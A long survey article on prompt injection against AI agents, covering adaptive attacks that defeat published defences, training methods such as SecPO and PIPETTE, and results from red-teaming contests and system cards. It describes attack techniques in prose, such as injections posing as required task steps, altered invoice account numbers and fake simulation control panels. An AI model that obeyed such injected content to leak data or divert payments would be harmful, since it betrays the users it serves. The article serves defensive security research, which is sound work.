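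A static test can reveal little about a model's robustness. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never worked, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of cases when there was no defence. Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is without them. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting, down from 75%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance over 80 cases. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

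The other results against prompt-injection defences are similar. AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to ignore injections, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, an earlier defence of the same type, failed in every case against the reinforcement-learning attacker, although the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.

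Attackers beat several defences by avoiding the behaviour the designers had expected. Repeating the user's task, as Prompt Sandwiching does, didn't help when an injection presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to take before finishing that task. Against DataSentinel, the attacker redefined the user's task instead of ordering a new one. The agent then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an agent with no defence. The attack's scoring used the probability that the second model would output the key. This was a fair test because Liu and colleagues allow the attacker full access to that model, so an attacker could run the same search on a private copy with an invented key.

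Attacks beat MELON with injections that took effect only when the user's real request was in the context. MELON's second run leaves that request out, so it showed nothing suspicious. The search reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence, because it happened to find injections that worked in one run and not the other. With full information about MELON, it reached 95%.

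People also broke these defences, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Most of their submissions failed, however. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on and no defence, compared with 0.4% when MELON was active. MELON didn't help GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, where the rate was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it. Each comparison covers only one user task and one attacker goal, and some defended agents did worse than undefended ones, probably because different people attacked each version.

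The two jailbreak defences need separate treatment because a jailbreak test has no honest task to protect. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. These figures support the general point about adaptive testing, but they don't measure how safe an agent is when it reads a stranger's email.

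Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing attack success rates across all 12 defences, because they mostly kept each original paper's benchmark and chose whichever attack seemed most promising. For example, an attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a certain phrase, while an attack on an agent may have to make it send an email. The AgentDojo results are easier to compare, but they only include utility without an attack, so they don't show how often agents finished the user's task while under attack. The study also left out CaMeL and other defences that fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted content. In most of the chosen scenarios, such a plan would have made the injected actions impossible.

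### Do defences learn what an attack looks like?

Developers train filters and models on example attacks that typically come late in the prompt and contain stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. A model can therefore learn to tell attacks from harmless text by position and wording rather than by what the text would make an agent do.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts using only harmless inputs. In one experiment, they put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without that training, the same model refused the second question 4% of the time.

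Li and colleagues ran filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then ran them again with those words removed. Protect AI's detector flagged 54% of the prompts with the words and 24% without them. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5% with them and 1.7% without. However, Deepset's filter flagged 88% with them and 87% without, so the words explain almost none of its false alarms. The paper's headline figure, that trigger words increase false alarms by up to 50 percentage points, is weaker evidence because it compares two different collections of prompts.

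These experiments measured false alarms, not missed attacks. But a filter that reacts to stock phrases is likely to miss an injection that avoids them, and many of the injections that got past filters in the tests by Nasr and colleagues read like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch those would also flag many genuine office notes. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard already cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's clean utility from 74% to 39%.

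### How good are automated attackers as a test?

Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong. The search attack used the same algorithm against eight defences, and a language model did much of the adapting that a human expert used to do. A developer can run such an attack cheaply before release, but interpreting the result is harder when the attack fails.

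In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr (2026) attacked agents that had no added defence, so the study tests only the attacks. They used 80 pairings of AgentDojo user tasks and attacker goals, and two attack methods. GCG uses the target model's gradients to choose 30 mostly meaningless tokens to place around the attacker's instruction. TAP has a language model write readable injections, then scores them and refines the best ones. It needs only the target's outputs.

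TAP did better than GCG despite having less access to the model. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a single reusable injection from TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG. GCG worked about as well with random choices in place of its gradients. A developer who reports that a defence withstood an attacker with full access to the model may therefore have tested it against one of the weaker methods.

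The choice of model to write the injections mattered even more. Reusable injections written by GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time against an undefended agent that also ran on GPT-5, but those written by GPT-5-mini succeeded only 0.4% of the time. A tester who used GPT-5-mini could have concluded that the agent was nearly immune. GPT-5-mini also tended to refuse to write injections. Before the researchers changed its instructions, 37% of its unsuccessful searches ended with an empty injection, and it sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them.

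Inaccurate scoring can also weaken the search. It relies on a second model to judge which injections are working, and only 29% of those judged successful against GPT-5 really were. A search with such a judge can waste much of its budget on injections that don't work. Attackers with the same budget can also differ widely in success. When Ma and colleagues gave five automated attackers equal budgets against one defence, the best succeeded 33.4% of the time and the next best 5.7%.

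Even a single set of runs can produce two very different numbers. The 4.7% for GPT-5 is an average over all the injections and repeated trials, but at least one of four independent searches found a working injection for 30% of the task pairings. The first number is relevant to someone who receives one random injection from this attacker, and the second to someone whose attacker can keep trying.

The injections that worked on GPT-5 differed from those that worked on the small model, Qwen3-4B, which often obeyed text that claimed authority and told it to drop the user's task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such commands. When unsure, it often asked the user for more details, which stopped the attack but also delayed the task. It was more vulnerable to content that looked as if it belonged in the document. In one bill-reading task, the attacker's payment details looked like part of the invoice, much as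 in attack B. GPT-5 said the account number looked odd and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's details in its work. Hofer and colleagues expect attacks to shift towards such content as models get better at resisting explicit commands. Filters that look for commanding language would do little to stop these attacks.

Humans still find attacks that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with participants in a human competition on the same 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, while the participants as a group broke all 29. The gap is partly due to the number of attackers, since the search ran once per scenario and sometimes hundreds of people tried the same one. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

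### Is this attacker realistic?

An attacker who emails a stranger's agent usually gets no reply that reveals what the agent did, and Zhu and colleagues assumed this when they designed MELON. The competitors, by contrast, could watch the agent reason, and the search attack had access to a filter's confidence. These tests may therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the weakness of the tester. Nasr and colleagues give a day on a GPU cluster as an example of what a secure defence should withstand. That is far more than the 2.4 hours or so per search that Hofer and colleagues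 report for a reusable TAP injection.

This reply shows that the defences offer no guarantee, but not that a blind attacker will get through. That depends on whether the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone who knows which model and filter a company uses can often set up the same combination, search for a working injection there with full feedback, and send the company only the finished version.

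Hofer and colleagues tested two of the obstacles to this plan. The first is that the attacker may not know what the user will ask. This hardly mattered on Qwen3-4B. Reusable injections did as well as those written for a specific task, and they lost little effectiveness in the travel suite, which the search had not used. On GPT-5, reusable injections still worked on new task pairings in suites the search had used, but they never succeeded in the travel suite.

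The other obstacle is that an attack developed on one model may not work on another. The injections GCG developed on Qwen3-4B worked 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This test didn't include TAP's readable injections, which might transfer better because they don't depend on odd token sequences.

The objection is therefore strongest when outsiders can't obtain the model or don't know what the agent is for. It is weak when the agent runs on a commercial model, uses an off-the-shelf filter and does a predictable job such as paying invoices, because an attacker can rent the same model and test attacks on similar invoices.

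## Can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Instead of adding filters or markers, a developer can train the model itself to treat an instruction inside a bill as part of the bill and carry on with the user's task. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), model providers now do this because warnings in the prompt don't reliably protect against hostile text. A model that ignored injections would keep working without leaking the user's data.

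### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the texts in a model's context by source. The operator's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then tool results. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't continue otherwise. The model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. For example, a bot that an operator set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to.

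The training data therefore needs examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. To make compatible ones, the researchers had a language model write a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and place the parts at different ranks. They then trained the target model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

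For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections, which they inserted into search results. The target model learned to give the answer it would have given without the injections. This training assumes that every instruction in a tool result is hostile. That is true in attack A, where the bill contains an order to send away private data, but not when a user asks the agent to complete the items on a to-do list, because those items are instructions the agent should follow.

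Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's resistance to attacks that extract the operator's instructions improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, improved by over 30%. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests. The more recent *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a finer ranking of five trust levels and penalises some violations more heavily than others during training.

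### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) borrows the fix for SQL injection. An application passes the prompt and the untrusted data as separate inputs to ordinary software, which joins them with separators made of reserved tokens and deletes any text in the data that imitates those separators. An attacker therefore can't insert a real separator to start a new instruction section.

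The model then has to learn what the separators mean. Chen and colleagues started with a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't learned to follow instructions. They avoided ordinary instruction training because they consider it a core cause of prompt injection, since it teaches models to act on instructions anywhere in the input. They trained the model on a mix of normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct response ignored that instruction.

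The analogy with SQL fails here because a model doesn't follow fixed rules as a database does. StruQ's software guarantees only that the separators are genuine, and whether the model follows them depends on its training. After training, hand-written attacks on a Llama model succeeded less than 2% of the time. TAP's readable injections succeeded 9% of the time, down from 97%, but GCG, the gradient attack, still succeeded 58% of the time.

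Training also makes labelling errors more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* points out that a trained model gives more influence to text that software has labelled as privileged. If an application pastes a stranger's email into the user's message, training gives the stranger more influence over the model.

### Learning from a good and a bad response

StruQ's training shows the model only correct responses. *SecAlign* (2024) adds an incorrect one for comparison. One of its training inputs leads to this pair:

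| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Generate a Python function for the provided data |
| Data | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Preferred response | A function that tests whether a number is prime |
| Rejected response | An answer to the question about dinosaurs |

The question about dinosaurs is the simulated injection. Software can produce thousands of these pairs by joining texts from existing training sets, so nobody has to write or grade responses. Meta SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, has the original model write both responses. The preferred one is its response to the input without the injection, and the rejected one is its response to the injected instruction alone.

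Both methods train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an input x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the strength of a model's preference is

G(x) = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to input x. G is positive if the model is more likely to give the preferred response. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

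DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ G_trained(x_injected) − G_original(x_injected) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the trained model's preference for the right response grows. Comparing this preference with the original model's keeps the trained model from changing so much that it loses other abilities.

According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign cut the success rate of both hand-written attacks and GCG to almost zero. It resisted GCG far better than StruQ did, but later search attacks still broke Meta SecAlign.

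### Why a fixed set of attacks teaches too little

*SecPO* reports a test of Meta SecAlign's training method on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack from 26.9% to 2.2%. But it made almost no difference against an adaptive attacker with up to 800 attempts per case, which succeeded in 63 of 80 cases against the trained model and 65 of 80 against the untrained one.

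One explanation is that many rules fit the same training examples. Meta SecAlign always puts the simulated injection at the beginning or end of the data, and the injection is usually unrelated to the user's task. A model can get these examples right by ignoring every instruction in the data or by ignoring only an abrupt change of subject at either end, and nothing in the training favours the more general rule. The experiments by Li and colleagues, in which trained models reacted to the position of harmless text, suggest that models learn such shortcuts.

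Adversarial training attacks the model while it is learning. Each new batch of examples contains the strongest injections a search can find against the current model. Once the model resists one type of injection, the search has to find another. The idea comes from image recognition, but searching for attacks is much slower with text, which for years made the method impractical for prompt injection outside large companies. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes automated attack search through self-play at scale, but according to *SecPO*, the recipes companies use in production remain proprietary.

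Attacking a model during training isn't enough by itself. *SecPO* cites ARLAS, an earlier method that trains this way but improved security on AgentDojo by only about 1%, even against weak static attacks.

### SecPO's search and its imaginary model

SecPO, published in October 2026, changes both the attacks in the training data and the loss. For each training example, an attacking model proposes eight injections. The model being trained responds to each, and a third model scores how far the response follows the injection. The attacking model uses the scores to write eight new versions. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection becomes part of the training example. The whole process took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

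The researchers trained the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the injections that had worked best on Llama instead of repeating this search. SecPO's main results on agents therefore come from a model trained on a fixed set of attacks, though a much stronger set than Meta SecAlign's.

The new loss is based on an imaginary perfect model, which the researchers call an oracle. Without an attack, the oracle responds exactly like the original model. With an attack, it responds as if the injection weren't there. Its response to an injected input is therefore the original model's response to the clean version of that input. Nobody has the clean version when a real attack arrives, but during training the developer does, having added the injection. So the original model can stand in for the oracle:

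SecPO loss = −log σ( β × [ G_trained(x_injected) − G_original(x_clean) ] )

This differs from DPO only in that the original model now gets the clean input. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model strongly tends to obey the injection, with a preference G of −40 on the injected input and +80 on the clean one. Partway through training, the model being trained has reached a G of 0 on the injected input, so it is as likely to give the bad response as the good one.

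With β at 0.1, the value SecPO uses, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (0 + 40) = 4 for DPO and 0.1 × (0 − 80) = −8 for SecPO. The strength of the training correction on this pair is proportional to σ(−4), or about 0.02, for DPO and to σ(8), which is almost 1, for SecPO. DPO barely corrects this example because the model is already much better than the original, while SecPO still corrects it strongly because the model is much worse than the oracle.

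The paper tests the two changes separately on SEP, a set of text tasks without tools. The table shows how often genetic search, the search attack from Nasr and colleagues, succeeded within 800 attempts.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign (simple injections, DPO loss) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Optimised injections, DPO loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Optimised injections, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

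Better attacks in the training data helped both models, but had less effect on Qwen, whose training injections had been optimised against Llama. The new loss then made up most of the difference. The saved injections also helped SecOPD, a separate method for protecting models that already reason before they respond. On the same SEP test, replacing SecOPD's injections with SecPO's cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

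### SecPO's results on agents

The researchers ran the genetic search on the five models they tested themselves, using 80 AgentDojo cases, the same number as Nasr and colleagues.

| Model | Clean utility | Attack succeeds within 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added training | 89.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta SecAlign | 87.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 90.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 11.3% |
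| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 90.0% |

The improvement over Meta SecAlign is far too large to be chance. The difference between SecPO and GPT-5.5 is two cases out of 80, too few to tell which is more secure. The paper's comparison also includes 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but that figure comes from *Render Before Reading*, which used only banking tasks and a different attack budget. All the agents in the table also had the user's request repeated to them, as in Prompt Sandwiching, so the 8.8% isn't quite the result of training alone.

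Clean utility hardly changed after SecPO training. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the SecPO model completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as the original model. It also still acts on what it reads. In one AgentDyn task, the user asked the agent to check the rating of some shoes and buy a different pair if it was below 4.0. The agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the user's budget.

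The AgentDojo results don't include how often the model completed the user's task under attack. *SecPO* reports this for DTaP, a benchmark with 1,838 cases of strong but fixed injections. The original model completed 65.8% of tasks under attack, and the SecPO model completed 74.5%. The attack success rate fell from 50.8% to 7.6%. In 75 runs the SecPO model completed the user's task but also did what the attacker wanted, so about 4 percentage points of the 74.5% may not be safe completions.

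The training also helped against a type of attack it never covered. When attackers wrote their instructions on images and had up to 1,600 attempts, they always got the original model to reveal private information, but never the SecPO model. This is evidence that the model learned more than the wording of the training attacks. The result is less clear for attackers who can inspect the model. On Llama, changing from the DPO loss to the SecPO loss lowered the success rate of one such attack, GCG, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but raised that of another from 9.7% to 10.6%.

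### When more attacks train a weaker model

SecPO searches separately for each training example. Developers can also train one attacking model, save every injection that works and use the collection to retrain the agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that do this by having both attack Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals.

PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attacks that weren't used in training. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%.

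The test had only 40 cases, so those figures represent 19 and 11 hijacks. The researchers chose cases in which simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model, so the rates come from a stress test and don't estimate how often hijacks would happen in ordinary use. They repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but only the first had a gap of more than two cases.

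The more secure copy also completed fewer clean tasks, 53 of 97 compared with 59 for the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, so some of its apparent security may come from doing less. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a more secure model, but only weak evidence that it makes a model worse.

He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. An attacking model earns a reward whenever an injection works, so it can keep reusing one successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The retrained agent may therefore have seen thousands of versions of a few tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* concludes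 that buyers should ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its tests covered, not how many attacks succeeded.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE gives the attacking model an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software condenses these descriptions into a list of 32 basic techniques. For every new injection, another model scores how well the list already explains it, from 0 for a new technique to 1 for a familiar one. The extra reward is

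novelty reward = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − score)

The attacking model gets no reward for nonsense text, because it doesn't work, and almost none for rewording an old trick, because the similarity score is high. The software rebuilds the list of known techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones on it, so the attacking model can't be rewarded for returning to them.

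When the researchers repeated the first comparison with PIPETTE's collection, the worst hijack rate on Qwen3-4B fell to 20%. The agent completed 58 of 97 clean tasks, about as many as the copy trained on PISmith's attacks. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, and nobody has compared the novelty scores with human judgments.

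### Checking each action against the request

The agent's own training can also go wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent one point if it completes the user's task without obeying the attacker, and zero otherwise. An agent that stops when it sees a suspicious bill gets the same zero as one that leaks the user's data, so it can't learn from the score which mistake to correct. Some retrained agents in the study became much less useful. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate correct responses to PISmith's attacks, it completed 16 of 97 clean tasks, down from 39.

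PIPETTE changes this training in two ways. It teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It also rewards individual tokens. The training software calculates how likely each token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and if it had been told to follow it. It rewards tokens that are more likely under the first instruction, which shows the agent where it went wrong.

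To measure what these changes do for the user, He and colleagues used ChatInject, a static attack that forges the labels a model uses to tell its inputs apart. The table shows some of their results on Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| MELON | 5.95% | 23.81% | 54.64% |
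| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the user's tasks, about half as many as an agent with no defence. When PromptGuard flags a tool result, the setup discards all of it, so if a flagged bill contains an injection, the agent never sees the amount the user owes. PIPETTE's agent can read the bill and ignore the injection. PromptGuard's clean utility doesn't reflect the lost tasks because it is measured without attacks.

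Adaptive attackers did better against PIPETTE. With about 250 attempts on each of the 40 hard cases, the genetic search succeeded in 2.5% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B (down from 17.5% before the training), 5% on Qwen3.6-27B (down from 70%) and 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI (down from 92.5%). On Qwen3.6-27B, utility under attack fell from 97.5% to 90%, though the attack had also succeeded in many of the tasks the original model completed.

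These rates look as good as SecPO's, but they were measured against a much weaker attacker. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, using standard prompts that contained nothing about PIPETTE, whereas SecPO was tested against injections written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hofer and colleagues found that the choice of the model that writes the injections can change the success rate more than tenfold. PIPETTE also searched for attacks only against the original model, so, as He and colleagues acknowledge, it can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining.

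### What trained resistance can promise

The attacks that still work on SecPO's model tend to present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one DTaP case, the user asks the agent to repair a software environment, and a project file adds a requirement to write and run unrelated code with weak cryptography. The agent makes the repair and also runs the code. More training on such examples might help, but agents often have to follow a project's setup instructions. *SecPO* describes this as an open problem, because the model must distinguish steps the user authorised from steps that are only relevant to the task.

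Attack B is even harder to stop, because the bill with the altered account number contains no instruction. A model that ignores every injected instruction will still pay the thief. PIPETTE's second check would also let the payment through, because the user authorised a payment and the check lets tool results supply the details. *SecPO* notes that an attacker could similarly use a false bug report to make an agent install a harmful package without telling it to.

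Training makes attacks more expensive. Successful attacks on SecPO's model cost a median of $13.20, compared with $2.56 for Meta SecAlign. These figures exclude spending on failed searches, but $13.20 is still a small price for diverting a payment. The weights of SecPO's model are also public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy.

A developer can promise that training lowers the success rate of the tested attacks, and the evidence for that is now strong. But training doesn't guarantee any limit on the success rate of other attacks. *SecPO* proves that, under certain assumptions, its loss is equivalent to rewarding secure responses while keeping the model close to the oracle, but this describes the training objective and doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave. Seven of the 80 AgentDojo searches succeeded within 800 attempts, and nobody knows how many of the other 73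 cases would withstand a better attacker.

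## How often do attacks still succeed against the latest agents?

Some developers now report that fewer than 1% of attack attempts succeed against their newest models. Whether this should reassure users depends on who wrote the attacks, how many tries they had and what counted as a success. The main public evidence comes from two contests in which people attacked agents for prize money, and from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models.

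### The 2025 red-teaming challenge

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the first contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, each with its own tools and rules. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 succeeded. Each deployment had a target behaviour, a specific act that broke the rules, and contestants got every model to perform every target behaviour.

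In many attempts the contestant acted as the user, for example by asking a medical assistant for another patient's records, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. Contestants could also plant text in untrusted content. These indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. Both rates are averages per session, so they can't be compared with the 3.4% success rate per attempt (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

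The paper also reports that about ten queries are enough to break nearly every behaviour on most models. To measure this, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks after the contest, up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, and replayed them on 19 models. A single query broke 20–60% of behaviours, depending on the model. The ten-query figure therefore applies to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, some of which had beaten the same model before, and contestants who started without one needed many more queries.

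### The contest for hidden attacks

Gray Swan's next contest lasted three weeks and covered only indirect attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, not counting exact duplicates, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios, but the success rates for individual models leave out four from a trial round.

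Contestants had more information than most criminals would have. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent read their text, and they knew which harmful tool call they had to produce. They could watch the agent's response and revise the injection as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. But they controlled only one passage in one source, and the agent had to take the harmful action in its next turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges.

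To count as successful, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and stay hidden. Software checked for the action. Then a language model read the agent's tool calls and final message and scored them from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the message concealed the attack. The attack failed if any score was too low. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the software and two used only the language model.

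This rule makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the second check, giving the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of harmful actions passed the second check, so its published rate of 0.5% suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Mentioning a payment in the closing message does little to help a user whose money the agent has already sent away.

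Contestants found at least one working attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate, in all 37 of the main scenarios. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, but after about 12,000 attempts contestants had still broken it in 13 scenarios. The organisers had asked the providers to switch off their filters, so these rates don't include the filters' effect.

### Why successes kept pace with attempts

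For every model, the number of successful injections grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same throughout. Contestants didn't run out of working injections or reach a point where nearly all of them worked.

But contestants could extend the straight line without finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact copies. A slightly reworded injection counted as another success, and contestants could reuse a trick in a different scenario. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 turned sharply upwards when contestants discovered templates like this.

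The 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025 isn't comparable with the overall 3.2% in the later contest. The first figure is calculated per session and the second per attempt, including the many attempts that contestants abandoned without submitting. The later contest also required concealment, allowed only one turn, and used different scenarios and a different set of models. Agents may well have improved in between, but the eightfold difference between the figures doesn't measure by how much.

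Gray Swan has turned the second contest into a series. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Repeated rounds could show a trend if some models and scenarios stayed the same, but the organisers write new scenarios for each round to keep the test from becoming outdated.

### Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5

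Attacks from the round in early 2026 now serve as a benchmark. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reports replaying 1,130 of them, drawn from 28 new scenarios and chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

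Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison doesn't cover OpenAI models later than GPT-5.6 or Google models later than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest because contestants had developed some of the attacks against it.

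The risk for GPT-5.6 Sol is also uneven across scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, almost twice the measured 20.0%. Successes must therefore be concentrated in some scenarios, where an agent is at greater risk than average.

The card includes three more tests. For coding and computer use (operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard), Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its injections by search and reinforcement learning. For browsing, it used attacks by professional testers. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on.

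| Test | Tries per scenario | How the attacks were developed | No added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | On the same scenarios, against earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | On the same scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
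| Browser | 10 | By professional testers | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes in 129 scenarios |

Attacks can succeed in a small share of attempts but a large share of scenarios. In the coding test, only 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 45, but these successes were spread over 13 scenarios. An attacker with 200 tries per scenario would therefore have succeeded in about a third of the scenarios tested. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. Fourteen scenarios are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true share of vulnerable scenarios anywhere from 0.2% to 34%.

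Robustness in one kind of task also doesn't carry over to another. Against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, 0.45% of the coding attacks succeeded, compared with about 30% of the browser attacks. VentureBeat noted a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, while a single attempt on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.

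None of the card's injection tables say how often the agent finished the user's task.

### What the added safeguards do

Anthropic's products use a set of probes as a filter. The probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

Attackers broke Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios, mostly because auto mode was on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result. Without safeguards, attackers broke Opus 4.8 in 81 of the scenarios and Mythos 5 in 71. With auto mode on, they broke Opus 4.8 in one and Mythos 5 in none. Opus 5 is much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 when neither has protection, but with auto mode on, the two differ by a single success in 1,290 attempts.

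Zero successes in 129 scenarios are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for similar attacks, and future attacks may differ. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive but describes it as a set of environments that already contain the attacks, which suggests that nobody rewrote the injections to get past auto mode. Adaptive search defeated filters in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so a test of auto mode would need an attacker who can see when it blocks something.

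Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. This makes attacks harder, but the protection is weaker if the same injection can get past both. Attack B, the bill with the changed account number, might do so because neither the text nor the payment looks unusual.

The coding and computer-use tests used only the probes, which had a smaller effect there. In coding, the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about two-thirds. So few attacks succeeded that some of the changes are noise. For Mythos 5, the number of coding scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11 with the probes on, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly.

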